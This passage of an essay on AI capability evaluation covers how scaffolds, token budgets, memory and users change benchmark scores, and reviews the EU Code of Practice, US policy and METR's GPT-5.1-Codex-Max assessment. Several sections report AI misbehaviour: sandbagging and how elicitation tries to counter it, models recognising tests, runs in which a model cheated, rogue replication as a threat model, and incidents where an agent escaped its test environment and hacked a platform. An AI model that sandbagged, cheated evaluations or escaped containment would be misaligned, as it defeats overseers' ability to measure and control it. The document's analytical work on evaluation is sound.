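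A newer experiment avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. So a better model can help a skilled user considerably. But this was a small pilot, and the task had a clear goal and an easily measured result, much like a benchmark.

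Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, looked for the same benefit in ordinary work. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these users and compared changes in their work with changes among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

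The share of pull requests merged within a week had little room to rise, because Fable 5's future users were already merging 92.7% before it came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, their authors had merged 95% themselves, so a merge usually meant only that the author was satisfied. Hua also counted how many pull requests developers merged per week, which has no such ceiling. After switching to a newer model, developers merged 2.4% more than those who did not switch, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%. That makes a large immediate increase in output unlikely, but a week is a short time, and some developers may have used the better model for harder tasks.

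Where other people do review the code, their time can limit how much software gets finished. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised programmers' productivity by more than they raised firms' software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. A test that scores each repair separately cannot show this bottleneck.

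### Contractors and maintainers

The people evaluators compare with AI systems can also lack context. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take humans, and those times often come from contractors who have never seen the code before.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) gave contractors some issues that maintainers of the same code had also resolved. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents' success rates on these issues were consistent with METR's other results when task length was based on the contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that time horizons correspond better to the work of a person with little context than to the work of someone who knows the project.

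If the same ratios held for longer tasks, a system with a five-hour time horizon would succeed half the time on tasks that take a maintainer between 17 minutes and one hour. The shop's owner might read "five hours" as most of a working day for the shop's own developer, which would be a serious overestimate. This may also help explain the results of METR's first trial, in which the developers knew their projects well and had less to gain from a system that didn't know them.

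The comparison with contractors is fair in itself, because both the contractor and the system start without knowing the code. The shop could use it to decide whether to give a one-off job to an AI system or to a newcomer. To compare a system with the shop's developer, an evaluator would have to decide whether the system may also use notes from months of earlier work.

Other choices about human times have the opposite effect. METR normally averages only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts makes models' time horizons 28–47% longer. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more secure than any claim that a system can do a certain number of hours of human work.

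### What a system can do at its best

Critics of isolated testing can reply that most of this evidence is about usefulness or reliability, while their claim is about what a system can do at its best. This is a good reply to the medical study, because the models could name relevant conditions when they had the facts, and they did not lose that ability when a patient left out a symptom. It is also a good reply to the developer trials, since a system may be able to do a task even if checking its work takes an expert more time than the system saves.

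Isolated tests overstate capability when they credit a system for a task it did not do. A memorised answer does not show that the system can solve the problem, and neither does a patch that passes the tests without repairing the fault. Those scores are too high even as measures of best performance. Reliability is also part of capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires a system to succeed reliably under some set of conditions.

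Dealing with obstacles can also be a skill. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. The models' performance would have dropped less in conversation if they had asked the right questions, so part of the drop reflects a skill that they lacked and the isolated test didn't measure. Programmers and AI systems need the same skill when they have to find out what a vague complaint means.

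Critics of isolated tests count tools, memory and a known user because people want to know what the system does in use. But use also includes vague requests, demanding reviewers and confused users. A critic who includes the aids but leaves out these obstacles describes neither the isolated system nor the one people have. Critics can consistently reply that they mean best performance, but then they give up the claim that isolated scores are too low for a typical product.

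A system's best performance matters most when the user is skilled and determined. Someone trying to break into a company's network would probably give the system every relevant detail, check its work and try again after each failure. Poor results among members of the public would therefore be little evidence that such a person would fail with the same model.

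## How to choose the conditions of a test

The right conditions for a test depend on the question it is meant to answer. A security team that wants to know how much damage an attacker could do with a model needs different conditions from a shop owner who wants to know how many faults the system will repair next month. An evaluator should write down the question first, then choose the tools, budget, memory and user to suit it.

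### Limits on possible harm

Suppose the shop's owner worries that someone will use an AI system to steal customers' card details. A test with one prompt and no tools would reveal little about this risk, because a thief would use whatever help was available. The evaluator should supply the strongest aids a realistic attacker could assemble, such as public hacking tools, a good scaffold, repeated attempts and a budget of thousands of dollars. If the claim is only about petty criminals, the evaluator can leave out aids that only a government could afford.

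A test score is normally a lower bound on capability, but claiming that a system is safe requires an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how developers try to get one. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month, and builds a test task to approximate it. The developer then elicits the best performance it can from the model on that task and uses the result to estimate an upper bound on the real risk.

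A developer can't hire real attackers, so it uses a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as whoever it replaces. For human attackers, this is a red team, people who try to misuse the system on the developer's behalf. Redwood Research gives the example of using 100 full-time contractors to stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists likely to try misusing the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't do serious harm with the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

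The developer may also need to test a stand-in for the model, because the model might sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose in a test and performing at full strength after release. The developer can test a version trained to comply with every request, or train a copy on the dangerous task itself. Neither method is certain to work. If a developer trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, it could still be sandbagging on one of those. Training on human demonstrations can also teach a model to copy human methods when other methods would work better for it.

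When scaffolds keep improving, it is hard to choose a red team that will be at least as capable as future attackers. A red team may outperform lone attackers today, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep building better scaffolds for it. Redwood Research accepts that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. It recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the test at intervals with the newest published methods, so that each result has to hold only until the next test. But repeated testing helps only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it after a bad result. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the safety case for an open-weight model depends much more on the forecast.

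### Which failures to fix

A red team also has to decide what to do when the model fails. METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation sort failures by how easily further work could remove them. Evaluators first give the model the best scaffold available and basic training in using tools. They then improve the set-up on one group of tasks and keep a separate group for the final score.

The guidelines call a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's ability and is easy to fix. Examples are a scaffold that cuts off part of the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Even during the final test, evaluators should correct for these failures by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, or by counting the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult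 technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce real failures on the practice tasks, but any that remain count against the final score.

In the guidelines, a failure is a "tradeoff" if fixing it would help on one task and hurt on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks. Evaluators may patch such failures during the final test, or fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

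Counting failed runs as successes gives evaluators a lot of freedom, so METR added checks. An outsider should be able to read the record of every failed run and confirm the evaluators' classification. Evaluators can try their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and see whether they recover the ability. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and another team can later test that claim. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses and had not shown by experiment that its categories were valid.

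Which failures count as spurious and which as real can also change. METR listed as a real failure the trouble models have compressing a long task's history into the context window. In 2026, changing two software settings removed much of that trouble for an OpenAI model on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

METR's treatment of failures makes sense for a test of possible harm. An attacker whose agent stops too early will restart it, so the evaluator shouldn't count that failure. A forecast of ordinary use should count it, because the shop's owner may just receive a bad repair. AISI's later guidance, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, also aims to find the upper limit of what people can do with a model.

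### Forecasts of ordinary use

To predict how the system will perform at the shop, an evaluator should sample the settings in which the shop will use it, including the unfavourable ones. If setting k accounts for a share w(k) of the work and the system succeeds there at a rate S(k), then

expected success = w(1)S(1) + w(2)S(2) + w(3)S(3) + …

Suppose half of the shop's faults reach the system as vague customer emails, and it repairs 40% of those. Another 30% arrive as clear written reports, and it repairs 65% of them. The remaining 20% come up during sessions with the developer, and it repairs 80% of those. Weighting each repair rate by its share of the faults gives a forecast of 55.5% repaired overall. A benchmark made only of clear reports would have given 65%, and a demonstration beside the developer would have given 80%.

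The shop's old support tickets are a reasonable source for the share of each kind of request, but people change what they ask for as they learn what a system can do. Some of the sample should also involve real users, because in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, results with a simulated patient were unrelated to results with real people.

### A standard scaffold for comparing models

To compare two models, a tester has to give both the same aids, or the effect of a better scaffold could be mistaken for a better model. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should agree on a standard scaffold for such comparisons. The paper points out that current scaffolds differ widely. One widely used test of tool use has a prompt of about 200 words that only fixes the format of the answer, while the open-source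 scaffold smolagents has one of about 2,000 words, with worked examples and a planning procedure. If a model leaves a stray comma in a command, one scaffold may record a failure while another corrects the comma and continues.

The standard would fix how the scaffold calls the model, stores its memory and reads its commands. Benchmark designers would still choose the tasks, tools and environment, but would have to supply a success criterion that software can check and an environment that always resets to the same state. Zhu and colleagues suggest smolagents as a starting point. Each release would have a version number, and nobody would compare scores across versions. Makers of products such as Claude Code could keep designing their own scaffolds, because the standard is only for measuring models.

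Developers train models to work in particular scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold can favor some models over others. Zhu and colleagues object to testing a model in a rival company's product, since the result partly measures how well the model works in a scaffold designed for another model. A neutral scaffold has a milder form of the same problem, because it will resemble some models' training scaffolds more than others'. Zhu and colleagues compare their standard to a wind tunnel, which holds the air constant so that engineers can compare wings, but engineers don't design wings to suit a particular tunnel.

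With a single standard scaffold, researchers also could not tell how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between models and how much came from V(fit), which Hardy and colleagues attribute to models suiting particular scaffolds. They could run each model both in the standard scaffold and with its maker's recommended settings, which would at least reveal a poor fit.

### The ARC-AGI-3 rules

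The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, withholds aids on purpose in ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. If a skilled human tester needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1 and a score of 0 for unfinished levels. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%.

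Under the rules in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the official leaderboard excluded custom scaffolds, and every model received the same short prompt and no tools. People could post results with their own scaffolds on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation does not normally verify. The best official score at release in March 2026 was 0.5%.

The foundation wanted to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, and a custom scaffold can contain a person's solution. To check this, it hired researchers to build general scaffolds while looking at only three of the public games, then tested those scaffolds on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one. In another game, it scored 0% with or without a scaffold. A scaffold that helps in only some games is probably supplying a strategy for those games, so excluding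 it was reasonable for this purpose.

However, the official set-up also withheld the model's own earlier reasoning and messages, which are not aids that anyone designed for the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The scoring formula squares efficiency, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. On levels that the model finishes either way, taking about 40% fewer actions would raise its score that much.

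People who play these games can remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so letting the model do the same makes the comparison fairer. It also adds no outside strategy, because the reasoning is the model's own. The way the software handled GPT-5.6 Sol's history clearly limited the model's performance, although the foundation's paper had concluded that the format of its requests to the models was not a limiting factor.

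The foundation's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but allowed general settings open to every customer, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The headline's comparison with Claude Opus 5 is doubtful because Opus 5's official score of 30.2% came from private games, while OpenAI used the public ones.

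The foundation now reports two results. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own method of preserving reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
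| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The Standard result is more useful for comparing models without their makers' software, while the Provider Adapter result is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. By December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a provider adapter, so that condition leaves no room to measure improvement. ARC Prize still leaves tools such as code execution off by default and does not enable web search because it could leak the private games.

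### Systems that change after release

Redwood Research recommends repeating tests because attackers' methods improve. A system that keeps notes or updates its weights also needs repeated tests because it changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that evaluators would ideally test such a system after every change, but frequent changes make this impossible.

They propose two more practical goals. Before release, evaluators can run copies of the system through many simulated histories, some ordinary and some hostile, and record how often a copy becomes less capable or less safe. After release, they can try to forecast how a particular user's copy will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such forecasts may face fundamental obstacles. The system's answers influence what its user asks next, so a small early difference between two copies could grow.

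A simpler test could be enough for the shop. The evaluator sets aside 20 faults that the system never sees in its ordinary work. Each month, the evaluator copies the system with its notes, runs the copy several times on those faults and deletes it, so that the test leaves no trace in the notes. On the same day, a second copy with empty notes attempts the same faults. If both copies do worse than last month, the vendor has probably changed the model or the scaffold. If only the copy with notes does worse, the notes are probably the cause. With 20 faults, the shop would notice only a large decline.

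### Cutting down 72 conditions

An evaluator who can't decide which conditions matter may want to test them all. Suppose the shop is considering three scaffolds (a simple command-line loop, the vendor's product and an elaborate custom scaffold) and four token budgets (1, 3, 10 and 30 million). The system may keep its notes or lose them after each fault. It may work alone, with a simulated developer or with the real one. That gives

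3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 conditions

and, with 100 faults and five attempts at each,

72 × 100 × 5 = 36,000 runs

At $10 a run, the full test would cost $360,000. The real developer would also have to sit through 12,000 of the runs, which at an hour each is more than six years of full-time work.

Most of these runs are unnecessary. The token budget affects the score, as AISI has found, but the evaluator can run every attempt with 30 million tokens and record what the system would have delivered at 1, 3 and 10 million. This leaves 18 conditions and 9,000 runs. The shop won't build an elaborate scaffold, so the evaluator can drop that scaffold from the test, which leaves 12 conditions. The developer needs to take part in only a small sample of the runs.

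For the remaining choices, the evaluator can start from the way the shop expects to use the system and change one thing at a time:

| Condition | Scaffold | Notes | User | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | Vendor's | Kept | Simulated | 500 |
| Without notes | Vendor's | Wiped | Simulated | 500 |
| Without a user | Vendor's | Kept | None | 500 |
| Simple scaffold | Simple loop | Kept | Simulated | 500 |
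| Isolated | Simple loop | Wiped | None | 500 |
| Real developer | Vendor's | Kept | Developer | 40 |
| Limit of 1 million tokens | Vendor's | Kept | Simulated | 100 |

The total is 2,640 runs, about 7% of the original number. The last condition tests METR's warning that a system may work differently when it is told its budget is small.

The isolated condition is included because aids can interact. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points in the Standard harness and almost nothing with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who varied the effort in only one of these setups would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

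Suppose the system repairs 70% of faults in expected use, 62% without notes, 64% without a user and 66% in the simple scaffold. The separate losses are 8, 6 and 4 points. If they simply add up, the isolated score should be

70 − (8 + 6 + 4) = 52%

If the measured score is 35%, the aids were substituting for one another. Perhaps the system could get facts that were missing from the notes by asking the simulated developer, and could get facts from the notes when there was no developer. Removing either aid alone then did little harm, but removing both left the system without the facts.

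The 500 attempts also give less certainty than they seem to. When the system keeps its notes, one early mistake can affect every later attempt in that pass, so five passes through the same 100 faults are closer to five long observations than to 500 independent ones. The evaluator should start each pass with empty notes, vary the order of the faults and report how much the results differ between passes.

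Other questions would need different conditions. A security evaluator would run a short pilot to find the strongest combination, then concentrate on the strongest scaffold, the largest budget and a skilled human user. Someone comparing two models could run both in the simple loop and in their makers' products, then see whether the same model does better each time.

### Keeping the claim within the test

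Even well-chosen test conditions support only some claims. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading an AI evaluation as scientists read one another's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, picking Vientiane from a list of four cities demonstrates less knowledge than naming the capital of Laos unprompted.

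Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out which claims survive when a system behaves differently in tests and in use. They are mainly concerned with safety claims about models that recognise a test, but their reasoning applies whatever the cause of the difference. They define

ED = P(test) − P(use)

where P is the rate of the behaviour in question, such as successful repairs. Suppose the shop's system repairs 70% of faults in the test and the evaluation differential, ED, is 15 percentage points. The claim that the system can repair such faults survives, because the test showed it doing so. The claim that it will repair 70% of them in use does not, since the true rate is 55%. If the owner requires at least 60%, the system passes in the test and fails at the shop.

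Averaging results over many conditions doesn't show how a system performs in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary systems, one that always succeeds in tests and never in use, and one that succeeds half the time in both. With equal numbers of test-like and ordinary runs, both average 50%. The shop's evaluator should therefore report each condition in the table separately. If nobody can faithfully reproduce ordinary use, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the claim about use as undetermined.

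A claim restricted to what the shop tested might read:

> In November 2026, the vendor's coding agent made 500 attempts to fix 100 past faults in the shop's code, and 70% of the attempts passed hidden tests. The agent had up to 30 million tokens per attempt, its notes from earlier faults, and a simulated developer who used a fixed list of facts to answer its questions. The test did not cover new features or faults in the payment system.

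Vishwarupe and colleagues would also report the date, the exact model version, the settings, the tools and any runs left out, because a provider can update a model without announcing it. These details should describe the actual runs, which can differ from the published policy. ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 a run, but the GPT-6 Astra runs in the table above cost between about $17,000 and $48,000 each.

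### What realism costs

The most realistic test of the shop's system would use its actual emails, customer records and months of conversation with the developer. Those records describe people who never agreed to take part in a test, and an outside evaluator or model provider could read them. The evaluator can replace names and addresses, but some faults depend on such details, as the double tax charge depends on a change of address. The shop has at least as much reason to ask providers to keep none of its data as ARC Prize, which requires this for its private games and still accepts that some data may leak.

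Realistic tests are also hard to repeat. Zhu and colleagues describe BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. When other researchers saved fixed copies of its web pages, they found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. A second evaluator testing the same model on the live web could get a lower score and not know why. Saved pages solve this problem, but the test no longer shows how a system copes when a website changes or blocks it. Zhu and colleagues accept that loss, which is probably reasonable for comparing models. For forecasting ordinary use, however, saved pages remove some of the obstacles that the evaluator wanted to include.

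The most serious risk of giving a system more aids in a test is harm to people outside the test. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model with internet access acted against a real software project. An evaluator who gives a system every aid an attacker might have also gives it the means to attack. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore need stricter limits on what the system can reach than tests of tax repairs do.

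The shop can avoid most of the danger by using a replica. The evaluator copies the code, connects it to a payment service that moves no money, fills the database with invented customers and blocks all other outgoing connections. But a replica may be easier to recognise as a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs that a model represented its situation as a test on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. These signs are a reason to check whether the model behaved differently, though they don't show that it did.

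After testing the system on the replica, the shop could let it work on a few real faults, with the developer approving every change before it reaches customers. Comparing its success rates on the replica and on the real faults would give a rough estimate of ED for supervised work. If the owner later removes the approval step, the estimate no longer applies.

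## What laws, laboratories and independent testers require

The online shop can choose how to test its coding agent, but developers of the most advanced models have less freedom when they test for large-scale harm. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the European Union's detailed rules for such tests in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

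The chapter addresses "systemic risks" from the most capable models and names four: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It does not govern how a company measures its agent's skill at unrelated tasks, such as repairing tax calculations.

The chapter formally applies to models, not AI systems. But signatories recognise that a model's effects depend on what surrounds it. When they assess a risk, they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that may contain the model and the computing power it will have in use.

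### The EU Code on elicitation

An appendix on elicitation addresses the critics' complaint by requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Its examples of what they can adjust include computation, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

It also sets two minimum conditions. Testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test the model as it is expected to be used, for instance with equivalent scaffolding and tools. The second condition matters because a company's own product may contain aids that a lone attacker couldn't build. Matching expected use differs from forecasting ordinary use, which would also include vague requests and other obstacles. A developer could not use those obstacles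 as a reason to accept a low score, because the purpose is to avoid underestimating a risk.

Expected use includes any product the developer plans or is considering. It also includes the ways people already use similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission cites this part of the appendix as one place where the Code deals with agentic use.

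The appendix does not mention memory, but it sets a general duty for tests to match a model's expected use. If a developer plans to put the model into an always-on agent such as Dots or Muse, that duty would seem to require testing with lasting memory and long unattended runs, at least where these could affect the risk. A developer could argue for a narrower reading, because the appendix's only examples of expected use are scaffolding and tools.

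The case for testing with a shared history is clearest for manipulation, because a model that knows someone's worries and opinions could plausibly be better at persuading that person. There is little evidence that rapport makes a model better at programming. The Code's definition of manipulation risk mentions personalised targeting and multi-turn conversations, and a tester who asked for a single persuasive message in a fresh session would miss both.

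The Code does not specify how much skill or money testers should assume that misusers have. It does specify this for the outside attackers from whom developers must protect their models, describing them as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer could reasonably use the same figures when testing a model's cyberattack skills. At about $10 per attempt, the average in AISI's earlier test, a tenth of that money would pay for roughly 10,000 attempts.

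Even a well-funded test may miss something, so the Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, capability gains after the test, and people getting around the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues leave its size to the developer, who must justify it.

Before release, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains how it elicited the model's capabilities and how scores varied between settings. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples won't reveal a rare problem, but they could expose a scaffold that regularly cuts off the instructions. The developer has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

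### When a developer has to test again

The developer must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It also runs lighter tests during development and after release, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users gain access. These lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation.

The developer must update its report, and the assessment behind it, if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, a larger budget for computation and a material change in how people use the model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing it. Adding lasting memory to a product could therefore require new tests if the memory materially affects what the model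 can do. For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or another exception applies.

These rules work less well for the systems that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe, in which each user's copy changes through use. A material change in capability can require an update even if the developer did not intend it, but someone has to notice the change first. The Code requires developers to monitor models inside their own products, with methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving logs. Those methods would probably catch a dramatic failure sooner than a gradual gain in a dangerous skill. A developer could look for such gains with the same kind of monthly test that the shop uses.

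Under the Code, developers can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on a set of lightweight benchmarks. If those benchmarks gave the model few tools or a small budget, they could miss an improvement that appears only with better tools or a larger budget. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the developer allow for measurement error and know of no difference in capabilities or affordances that could materially raise the risk.

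### Legal force since August 2026

The Code is a voluntary framework, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. The binding obligations are in the EU's AI Act, and signing the Code is one way for a developer to show that it meets them. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

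The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions as the office's preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

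The first such case began within months. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, describes the office's requests to both companies for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Commission was assessing the companies' replies by December 6, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month.

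The incidents mainly concern containing agents, so the outcome may reveal little about how strictly the Commission will enforce the duty to elicit a model's full capability. The two are connected, though, because the realistic tools that the elicitation rules call for also make a test more dangerous.

### The US executive order and accord

US President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that lets developers submit their strongest models for federal review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The order also gave several agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Defense One, 2026), 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

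Keeping such a benchmark secret prevents developers from training on its tasks and attackers from learning from them. But outsiders also cannot check whether the benchmark supplies tools or a large token budget. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, criticises the government's handling of new models as almost entirely secret and argues that it amounts in practice to a licensing regime.

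Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord of September 2026, a separate set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

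These deadlines could improve testing only indirectly. The January standards are for safety controls, and a control can work as designed even if its designers underestimated the model it was meant to contain. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its own standards would miss that mistake. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

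Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and could gain from stricter rules about who may do such work. The question is still a good one, because eliciting a model's best performance takes different skills from checking that a company has followed its procedures.

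### Company frameworks and system cards

Large developers also publish their own frameworks, which commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force in November 2025: version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

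Under the EU Code, a company's framework normally defines risk tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Test conditions can therefore determine which safeguards the company has to use. Suppose a model reaches the next tier only with a good scaffold and 50 million tokens. If the company stopped every attempt at 5 million tokens, it would keep the weaker safeguards and could sincerely report that it had followed its framework.

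The Code requires developers to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. Evidence that models keep improving at much larger budgets, such as AISI's finding on cybersecurity, could be such a reason.

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' disclosures with the Code's appendix on elicitation. It notes that Anthropic used flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For some tests related to biological and other weapons, the company also reported whether any of five attempts succeeded.

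Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds is a cautious choice for weapons tests. Someone with five different answers to a laboratory problem may need weeks of work to find out which is right, and may never find out. The score therefore probably overstates how much the model would help a novice, but a developer trying to set an upper limit on risk has good reason to accept an overestimate.

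Outside testers have since used larger budgets, such as the 100 million tokens per attempt that AISI allowed in some of its cybersecurity tests.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Test scores are only one part of a judgement about risk. In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to keep itself running and prevents people from shutting it down. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, and that further development over the next six months was also unlikely to bring about either danger if existing trends continued.

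METR first measured the model's time horizon, which was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It used its own scaffold because preliminary checks suggested that two alternatives, including OpenAI's Codex, would do worse.

The estimate also depended on how METR scored the runs. It had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and it had found seven tasks that seemed faulty. Counting the successful cheats as successes and dropping those seven tasks raised the time horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the main estimate for the same model, tools and budget. METR judged even the higher figure far from concerning.

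Next, METR allowed for later improvement by extending the past trend in OpenAI's models. It assumed that the company might already have had similarly capable models 60 days before release, and used a figure near the top of the forecast range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the forecast stayed below 20 hours, still less than it thought either danger required.

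The last step was to relate benchmark tasks to real-world events. METR treated its scores as a rough upper limit on real performance, since agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Critics of isolated testing assume the opposite, that scores understate real performance. METR's assumption seems safer for rogue replication, where a system would have to deal with banks, police and fraud investigators on its own, than for research inside an AI company, where skilled staff can supply context, repair the agent's mistakes and pay for many attempts.

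The conclusion also depended on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. If OpenAI had later given the model such work unsupervised, that would have removed part of the basis for METR's judgement without changing the model's score.

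### What outside testers need

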